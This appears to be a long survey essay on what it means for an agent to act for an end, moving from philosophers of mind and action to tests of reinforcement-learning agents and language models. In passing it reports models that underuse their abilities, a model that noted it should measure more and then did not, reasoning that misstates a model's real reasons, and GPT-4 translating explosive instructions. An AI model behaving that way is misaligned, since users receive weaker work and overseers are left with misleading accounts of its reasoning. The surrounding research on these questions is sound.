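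In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later lectures, Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, the system's ability to compensate for disturbances. A ball in a bowl seems to have both, since it returns to the bottom from any side and after any push. Nagel excluded it by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. In the bowl, the ball's displacement fixes the force that pulls it back, whereas in a heated house the weather and the furnace can vary separately, and only the thermostat links them.

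In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised two problems for such accounts. The first is that the goal may be absent. A cat crouching in front of an empty mouse-hole is waiting for a mouse, but no signal from a mouse can guide it and its waiting will not end in a catch. The rats in Tolman's sunburst maze were in a similar position, because the food box was gone. A defender of Braithwaite can reply that the same behaviour would lead to a mouse in other circumstances. But this reply raises Scheffler's second problem, that several goals can fit one behaviour. In some circumstances the cat's waiting would lead to a bowl of cream, and the variancy does not explain why the mouse is its goal and the cream is not.

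Scheffler suggested identifying the goal of a behaviour by looking at how it was learned. If an infant now cries because crying brought its mother in the past, we can say that it cries to bring her. This approach seems promising for agents trained by reward, since the experimenter has a record of what was rewarded. But that record can fit two goals equally well, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. A tester has to think of the rival goals before designing a trial to distinguish them.

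### Predicting by assuming a purpose

Daniel Dennett gave the most influential modern account of this kind in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). An observer who takes this stance treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do what serves those wants. If this method predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thinks there is.

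A critic can object that, on this account, a lectern believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power, because we already expect lecterns to stay where they are. Taking the intentional stance is justified only when it lets us predict something we could not easily predict otherwise.

He also denied that every belief needs its own internal state. In his example, a programmer says of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful and accurate, although no part of the program contains that instruction. Similarly, an agent could believe that the window leads to food without having a means-end representation, which, as defined here, must be an internal state. Dennett expected systems with such rich behaviour to be complex inside, but he did not think this complexity was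 what made the attribution true.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objected to all accounts that consider behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block judged it to have the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence belonged to the programmers. A similar machine could pass any finite set of substitution tests by looking up the right response to each blockage.

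The usual reply is that no one could build Block's machine, just as no real agent could store the table of answers that would satisfy the theorem by Richens and colleagues. If each of ToolMaze's 270 tools is either working or broken, there are 2²⁷⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁸¹, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted that his machine could not physically be built, but he thought its conceivability was enough to show that intelligence does not consist in behaviour alone.

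Block's argument works against a definition, but the reply to it lets an experimenter testing a real network ignore the complete table. The more realistic worry is that the network follows a short rule that covers most cases, such as "use the tool with the most similar description", because size alone cannot rule out such a rule.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes Dennett's idea quantitative. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A utility function U represents the goal by assigning a value to each outcome.

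The measure needs a prediction for imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. For a single choice in situation s, the predicted probability of action d is:

p(d|s) = exp(β U(d,s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′,s))

Here U(d,s) is the utility to expect from the action, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β sets how strongly the imagined agent favours better actions. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always takes the best one. Among all policies that do equally well, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. With n available actions, the score is:

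MEG = max over β of the average of [ log p(d|s) − log(1/n) ]

The average is over the choices the agent makes. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and cheese lies on one side. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because the formula then predicts 80%. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative and such consistency is unlikely to be an accident.

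Applied to the first choice outside the food room, the measure separates the two agents once bricks fill the doorway. The options have the values calculated earlier, and each agent always makes the choice shown:

| Situation | Value of lever, key, window | Agent with world model | Cached agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 9, 8, 6 | Lever: MEG 1.10 | Lever: MEG 1.10 |
| Bricks in the doorway | 5, 4, 6 | Window: MEG 1.10 | Lever: MEG 0 |

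The cached agent scores exactly 0 because the lever now has the middle value, and no β makes the middle option more likely than one in three. But an agent that had simply learned to choose the window when it sees bricks would also score 1.10.

The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate states, which they call "pseudo-terminal goals", it scores at least as high for those states as for the target. If the food room had no window, an agent that pulled the lever to get food would score at least as high for the open doorway as for the food. A substitution test can separate means from end, because an agent that wants food no longer needs the doorway once a window provides another way in.

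Scheffler's problem of several goals also arises in one of their experiments. In a grid with a cliff, the researchers widened the target area from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. When the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for.

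The choice of what to measure also matters, because with a flexible enough utility function, any agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the maximum score for "aiming" at its own actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. The score applies only to the situations in which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing an agent under changed conditions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

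### Unwilling or unable

A low score can mean that an agent does not pursue the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and compare an agent with the best it could do at its own level of ability:

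GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement contains random error. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task.

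Suppose there are five blocks with heights drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm. On average, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall, and a tower of the two tallest is 17.5 cm. One model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.6. Another model measures so poorly that it could average at most 16.2 cm, and it does. Its score is 1 because it uses all of its ability, even though its towers are no taller on average than the first model's.

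Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier. Most did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. A prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

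They also tested persistence with a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, after which the model could give up or rebuild. Apart from the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more generally scored higher on the other tasks.

A model might score low for reasons other than unwillingness. It might be able to measure accurately but lack the means-end knowledge that accurate measurement helps it build a taller tower. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check for this, and report that the models nearly always had the right general approach. Gemini's remark fits that finding, though a model can know that it should measure the blocks without knowing how much each extra measurement would help. A model may also have been trained towards other goals, such as finishing quickly, while the measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

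The same comparison would improve the tests with broken tools. An experimenter could first check whether a model can use the substitute tool when told to, and then count only the failures that are not due to inability.

### What the scores depend on

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can claim to measure an objective property. Their first example is MacDermott's mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can lead to cheese, so searching is no better than wandering, and the measure cannot distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues assign a score of 0 when an agent cannot affect the goal, so a mouse that searches hard scores the same as one that sleeps. The case is much like Scheffler's empty mouse-hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think that accounting for an agent's ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could in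 theory help with some of these cases.

Their objection about detail is more fundamental. One can add another condition to any description of a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit both versions. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or be satisfied with getting it later. Even a grid with two mice is hard to analyse, because each mouse's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

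Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent does not solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against examining activations, which researchers have used to redirect the taxi network and the network that plays Heist. Rajcic and Søgaard's other point is stronger. A mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow, so its goal depends partly on what the yellow things around it are.

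They conclude that a score describes how well a model of an agent fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this and reply that some models predict better than others, whatever the observer prefers. Experiments can also settle some questions of detail. If the tester puts yellow wax in one arm of the maze and white cheese in the other, the mouse's first choice is evidence about whether it was after something yellow or after cheese. No series of trials will eliminate every alternative description, but a tester usually needs to decide between only a few. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about their goals.

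On the purely behavioural versions of these views, an agent that passes a substitution test acts for the end, at least across the range of obstacles tested, whatever its activations show. James would instead treat the pass as evidence of an inner idea of the end, which further evidence might overturn. If the agent fails although it could have used the substitute, it pursues the end over a narrower range, or its behaviour fits some other end better. On the behavioural views, language agents that usually replace a broken tool therefore count as pursuing the task when they do so, but when they carry on though no tool can do the job, they behave more like James's iron filings pressed against the card. Whether they chose the replacement by matching tool descriptions or by representing what each tool contributes would matter only if the two kinds of agent responded differently to some further obstacle.

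## Philosophical accounts on which the agent must represent the means as a means

On stricter accounts, an agent that switches from the lever to the key does so for the sake of the food only if it represents the key as a way to get food and switches because of that representation. Varied behaviour is not enough on these accounts, because two agents could respond identically to every obstacle while only one of them was acting for an end.

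### Davidson's belief-desire pair

Donald Davidson gave the standard version in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind, and the attitude and belief together cause the action. The causal condition is needed because people can have a reason for what they do without acting for it. A man may want exercise and know that walking to the shop is exercise, yet walk there only because he has run out of milk.

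On this account, switching to the key counts only if a belief about what the key does helped cause the switch. A correct first choice at the bricked-up doorway is some evidence that it did. Better evidence would be that changing the activations that encode what the key does also changes the agent's choice.

Even that might not be enough, as Davidson showed in 1973 with the case of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His belief and desire cause the movement they would justify, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of specifying how a belief and a desire must cause an action for it to be intentional.

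Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose that the activations encoding "the key opens the door" also strengthen a tendency to turn left, and the key hangs on the left. Erasing the activations would stop the agent from fetching the key, and an experimenter might conclude that the agent had been using the information. The experimenter could check by hanging the key on the right and seeing whether the agent still turns left. A common reply to Davidson's problem similarly requires the belief and desire to keep guiding the action as circumstances change, not merely set it off. The intervention on the taxi network by Beckmann and colleagues provides evidence of this kind of guidance, because each inserted pattern usually produced whichever turn was correct from the inserted intersection.

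Davidson also argued that a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and that it can have this concept only if it can interpret speech. If so, no maze experiment could show that a rat acts for a reason. But his causal condition doesn't depend on this argument, so an experimenter can use the condition without accepting the argument.

### Anscombe's series of answers

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe started from the question "Why?" instead of from causes. Her example is a man pumping water into the tank of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the man knows that the people inside will die. He is moving his arm up and down to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer to "Why?" gives the end of the activity before it, and each activity is a means to the next. His arm also casts a moving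 shadow on some rocks, but this is not part of the series, because if we ask why he is doing it, he may say that he hadn't noticed.

The same movements can belong to a different series. If the man is only doing his usual job for his usual pay and doesn't care about the poison, he knowingly supplies poisoned water but does not pump in order to poison anyone.

Anscombe held that animals can have intentions even though they can't say why they act. A cat stalking a bird crouches and creeps with its eyes fixed on it, and we describe the crouching as part of the stalking. When an agent can't speak, a substitution test can help show which of its actions are means to which goals. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If the house turns out to be empty, he should stop if he was pumping to poison the people inside, but carry on if he was pumping for his pay.

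Switching from a broken lever to the key would show that the agent uses them to open the door, but not that it opens the door to get food, because an agent that simply liked opening doors would switch too. Bricking up the doorway is a more informative test, because an agent that opens the door to get food should then stop using the lever and the key, whereas one that likes opening doors should still use them.

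Language agents can answer "Why?", but in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) warns against relying on what they write. He cites evidence that models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer, and he expects it to omit much of what influenced them. An agent's statement that it is fetching a key to open a door is therefore better evidence if the agent also leaves the key alone when the door is gone.

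### Bratman's plans

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intention involves a commitment that beliefs and desires do not capture. Someone who intends to be in London on Friday has settled on being there and now has to settle other questions, such as whether to go by train or by car. Bratman's principle of means-end coherence requires, roughly, that if you intend an end and believe you will not achieve it unless you settle on a means now, you either settle on one or give up the end. The principle does not place this demand on someone who merely wants to be in London.

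He illustrated the role of intention with two bomber pilots. One plans to bomb a school in order to terrorise the enemy population. The other plans to bomb a munitions factory and expects the explosion to kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die, but only the first intends it. The first pilot has to work out how to cause the deaths, must avoid any other plan that would lead to an evacuation, and will change his target if the children move, while the second will bomb the factory wherever the children are.

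On Bratman's account, therefore, the agent must do more than choose a correct first substitute. If the key is in a drawer, the agent should open the drawer and stop any preparations that only the lever required. Among the language-agent experiments, the ToolMaze tasks that need a different sequence of tools come closest to testing this, because the agent may have to abandon results that the new sequence cannot use. Where no tool could do the job, coherence required the agents to give up the goal, but most of them carried on.

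Means-end coherence is a standard for rational agents, but people sometimes violate it even though they certainly have intentions. A few incoherent runs may therefore show only that an agent plans badly. But if an agent almost never adjusts its other steps when a means fails, we have little reason to say that it has plans in Bratman's sense.

### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the belief-desire account into experimental tests in 1990. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if the action depends both on what the animal has learned about the action's consequences (the belief criterion) and on whether the animal currently wants the outcome (the desire criterion). The devaluation experiments with lever-pressing rats test the desire criterion.

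For the belief criterion, Heyes and Dickinson discussed an experiment by Wayne Hershberger in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick, but twice as fast. Running towards the bowl therefore drove it away, and walking away from it brought it closer. The chicks kept running after the food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the chicks' approach was not based on a belief that it would get them the food, even though approaching food looks like a clear case of acting for an end.

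In a later exchange with Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, Heyes and Dickinson rejected the defence that animals like the chicks act rationally on a false belief in experiments where approaching cancels the reward. They pointed out that the food an animal gets for withdrawing makes it approach again. A rational animal would withdraw more.

The agents outside the food room show that both criteria are needed. A cached agent in the chick's place would eventually learn to walk away from the bowl, because its stored value for approaching would fall and its stored value for withdrawing would rise. It would pass the belief test but fail the desire test. A successor agent would pass both with enough practice. To exclude it, the experimenter has to change an action's consequences out of the agent's reach, as with the bricks in the doorway, and score the agent's first choice.

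Heyes and Dickinson also argued that a cognitive map can affect an animal's behaviour without the animal using it as information about the world. They held that only experiments on how actions depend on their consequences can show whether the animal uses the map this way. By this standard, reading a map from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses it as information about the world.

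### A means the agent has never used

A stricter condition applies to the means itself. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, suggests that animals use a means only if they or their ancestors have already used it to reach some end, whereas humans can learn by observation that a new means would work. The published version, *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), opens with Papineau planning a haircut one morning. The local barber will want to talk about philosophy, so he should go to Camden Town instead. The underground will be crowded, so he will walk, and he should put on suitable shoes now. He may never have put on those shoes for a haircut before, but he can see how they would help.

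Most of the tests described so far do not meet this condition. Both agents had used the window in training, though only outside the food room, and Tolman and Honzik's rats had run down all three paths. A test that would satisfy Papineau might have the agent watch a machine open a hatch with a crank, then find the lever, key and window all blocked. The agent would pass if it turned the crank at the first opportunity, but not if it discovered by trial and error that the crank works.

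Language agents complicate the condition because they can read what a tool does before they first call it, which is closer to observation than to practice. But an agent that just picks the tool with the most similar description may also be using that tool for the first time, so using a new means doesn't by itself rule out that the agent is only matching descriptions.

The philosophers Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe disagree with Papineau about animals. On their account, an agent reasons instrumentally when it represents a state that has no value in itself as making a difference to whether a goal comes about, and acts to bring about that state for that reason. The agent must represent how things in the world affect each other, not only what follows from its own movements. It doesn't need language to do this, since a diagram with arrows from causes to effects can carry the same information. Camp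 and Shupe also expect the agent to be sensitive to how good its information is.

Camp and Shupe think some animals meet these conditions. In one of the studies they cite, Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. Rats that later heard the tone looked for food, as if they inferred that the light had come on. But rats that produced the tone themselves by pressing a newly added lever looked for food less often. This makes sense if they represented the light as the cause of both the tone and the food, because a tone they had produced themselves was not evidence that the light had come on. An agent that had only associated the tone with food would have looked for food equally often in both cases.

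The same design would work for the earlier example of a lever that lights a lamp and opens a door at the same time. An agent that has only watched this happen gets a switch that lights the lamp directly. If it represents the lamp as a side effect of the lever, it should not flip the switch to open the door.

Sensitivity to information is harder for current language agents. Camp and Shupe point to dolphins and rhesus monkeys that choose an easier, less rewarding task when they are likely to get a difficult one wrong. Agents in ToolMaze rarely questioned a plausible but faulty result. By this standard, their correct switches after an explicit error would be stronger evidence of reasoning about means if they also checked results before using them.

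### Intention as a substitution test

Two groups of computer scientists have turned the difference between a means and a side effect into a calculation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, put this as a question about substitutes. An agent that does a intends outcome o if guaranteeing o under some other action a′ would make a′ at least as good:

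U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here U is the value the agent expects, according to its own model of what causes what. Suppose pulling the lever has a value of −1 in itself, opens the door, gives access to food worth 10, and makes a noise. The only alternative is to do nothing. Pulling is then worth −1 + 10 = 9.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of doing nothing | Value of pulling | What the agent does |
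|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | Pulls |
| Food | 10 | 9 | Stops pulling |
| Open door | 10 | 9 | Stops pulling |
| Noise | 0 | 9 | Pulls |

The agent therefore intends the food, which is its end, and the open door, which is a means, but not the noise, which is a side effect. To distinguish the end from the means, the experimenter can guarantee the open door and remove the food. The open door then has no value to the agent, so it has no reason to pull.

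Some actions have several ends, and guaranteeing any one of them would not make the agent switch to another action. If the room contains food worth 5 and water worth 5, pulling is still worth 9. The agent keeps pulling if only the food is guaranteed, because doing nothing is then worth 5, but it stops if both are guaranteed, because doing nothing is then worth 10. Both definitions therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, as long as no smaller set would make the agent switch. This condition excludes the noise, because guaranteeing the food and water is enough without it.

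The condition can also exclude an outcome that the agent clearly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student for whom studying has a value of −1, good grades 10, and the job that follows from good grades another 10, so studying gives a total of 19. If the grades are guaranteed, the job follows anyway, and not studying gives 20. If only the job is guaranteed, not studying gives 10, so she still studies. Guaranteeing both would stop her from studying, but guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to do that. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the grades as a means from what she values about them. The definition then gives the right answer, but the correction shows how much that answer depends on the choice of variables.

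The verdict also depends on which alternatives we consider. Compared with doing nothing, the agent pulls the lever to get food. Compared with using the key, which takes 2 units of effort and opens the same door, pulling's only advantage is that it saves effort. With the food guaranteed, the key is worth 8, still less than the lever's 9. If we also guarantee that using the key takes no more effort than pulling the lever, the key is worth 9 and the agent has no reason to prefer the lever, so relative to the key, it intends to save effort. Both answers are reasonable, but an experimenter who wants to know why the agent acts at all has to include doing nothing among the options.

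The two definitions differ on outcomes the agent cannot influence. Ward and colleagues imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gains most when a user falls asleep with the app open, though it cannot influence whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts the best outcome the agent considers possible as intended, so it implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep with the app open. Ward and colleagues prove that on their definition an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, in its own model, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome.

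Neither definition fully solves the problem of deviant causal chains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that when Davidson's climber lost his grip, he had no other action available, so letting go was not intended. This gives the right answer, but it assumes we can already tell losing one's grip from choosing to let go, which is the distinction we wanted to explain.

### Applying the test to trained agents

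The calculation so far uses the agent's own model and values, which an experimenter usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, based only on whether the agent changes its policy when someone fixes the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

Without these assumptions, the behavioural version attributes intentions very easily. A thermostat "intends" a warm room, because it no longer turns on the heating if the room is guaranteed to stay warm. A cached agent that has sometimes found the door already open can have a separate response to that situation and walk in without pulling the lever. As with blocked paths, the result is more informative when the guaranteed state is new to the agent.

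Ward and colleagues used the behavioural version to interpret the agents that had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Such an agent still ran to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. They also tried the test on GPT-4, giving it the goal of making a user say "banana" and telling it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This is what we would expect if it treated "monkey" as a means. But the instructions stated the link and asked GPT-4 to reason logically and write its reasoning down, so the result shows that it could follow a means-end relation it had been given.

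Another of their tests shows how guaranteeing an outcome can give a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. A control could add a sentence that names the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it.

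An agent that finds a substitute for a blocked means shows that it can reach the end another way. A different test is to provide in advance whatever the means was meant to achieve. If the agent then drops the means, it wasn't pursuing it for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues came close to this test when they removed the locked door, and GPT-OSS-20B then mostly left the key alone. Few of the other experiments with language agents included such a trial. One could give an agent the customer's ID at the start and see whether it still calls the tool that looks it up.

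### Does the link have to be written down?

All these accounts except Anscombe's require the agent to represent, in some form, that the means leads to the end. A network could do this with a separate pattern for "the lever opens the door", or it could spread the fact across thousands of weights that also do other things.

Dennett's example is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". Suppose it scores moves by a formula that happens to favour an active queen. Under the behavioural test, the program might count as intending to get its queen out, because it would do something else if the queen were already out. Yet it has no representation of what getting the queen out early achieves. A second program might search several moves ahead, find that bringing out the queen wins a piece, and play the move for that reason. Both programs fit Dennett's description, but only the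 second has a means-end representation.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor held that a belief or desire can cause an action only if the system contains an explicit representation of it. He allowed an exception for rules, which can be built into the way the system works.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) explains why some such exception is unavoidable. The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. The same would happen to an agent that stored "I want food" and "pulling the lever leads to food" but also needed a stored rule telling it to act on such pairs. It would then need another rule telling it to apply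 that one. At some point the agent has to act on what it represents without a further rule telling it to.

Carroll's argument covers only the step from premises to action, so it does not show, as is sometimes claimed, that nothing about means and ends has to be explicit. An agent could still separately store the particular fact that this lever opens this door. A cached policy goes much further than the argument requires, because it turns both the general rule and the particular facts into a readiness to act.

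A practical compromise is to ask how far a single correction spreads. If an agent stores the link between lever and door in one place, then changing it there should change every choice that depends on it, including choices the experimenter never trained. Chalmers describes a similar edit, in which researchers changed a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised visitors to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that its travel advice and geography relied on the same stored fact. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Since only some uses relied on the edited fact, "explicit" here seems to be a matter of degree.

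### Plans in activations and knowledge in weights

Where an experimenter should look for the link between means and goal depends on whether the agent is using it. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would hold active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. An agent could therefore know that the window leads to food even on days when it pulls the lever, and a probe trained on its activations from those days might find no trace of the window.

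A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks knowledge of a means. The experimenter should also probe just after the usual means fails, when the knowledge is needed. Plans are easier to find because they have to be active while the agent carries them out. For example, Claude's activations at the line break of the carrot couplet indicated the word that would end the next line, while what it knows about rhyming in general must lie in its weights. The experiment that uncovered the taxi network's links between streets made knowledge stored in the weights show up in the activations.

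Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of what an AI system judges and aims at. His simplest example lists the goal of winning a chess game, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win it, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Such a log would contain the end, the means and the link between them. But the agent could have chosen the move for some other reason, as Davidson's distinction implies. Chalmers also proposes recording which attitudes led to which, which would show that the agent aims at the queen move because it aims to win.

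Current methods are far from producing one. Chalmers points out that a probe needs examples where the right answer is known, which is possible for facts about a game board but much harder for goals. Features like those found in Claude mostly correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how they are related. "Lever", "door" and "food" could all be active both in an agent that was pulling the lever to get the food and in one that was avoiding the lever because the food was spoiled.

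He does not think that a system needs sentence-like symbols to have beliefs and goals. Many theories explain what an internal state represents by the information it carries, by how the system uses it, or by both. Pairing probes with activation interventions fits these theories, because probes test for information and interventions test for use. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several such theories, but they treat dispositions to act as a separate question. A model could represent that keys open doors, having read it in thousands of stories, and still call its tools out of habit.
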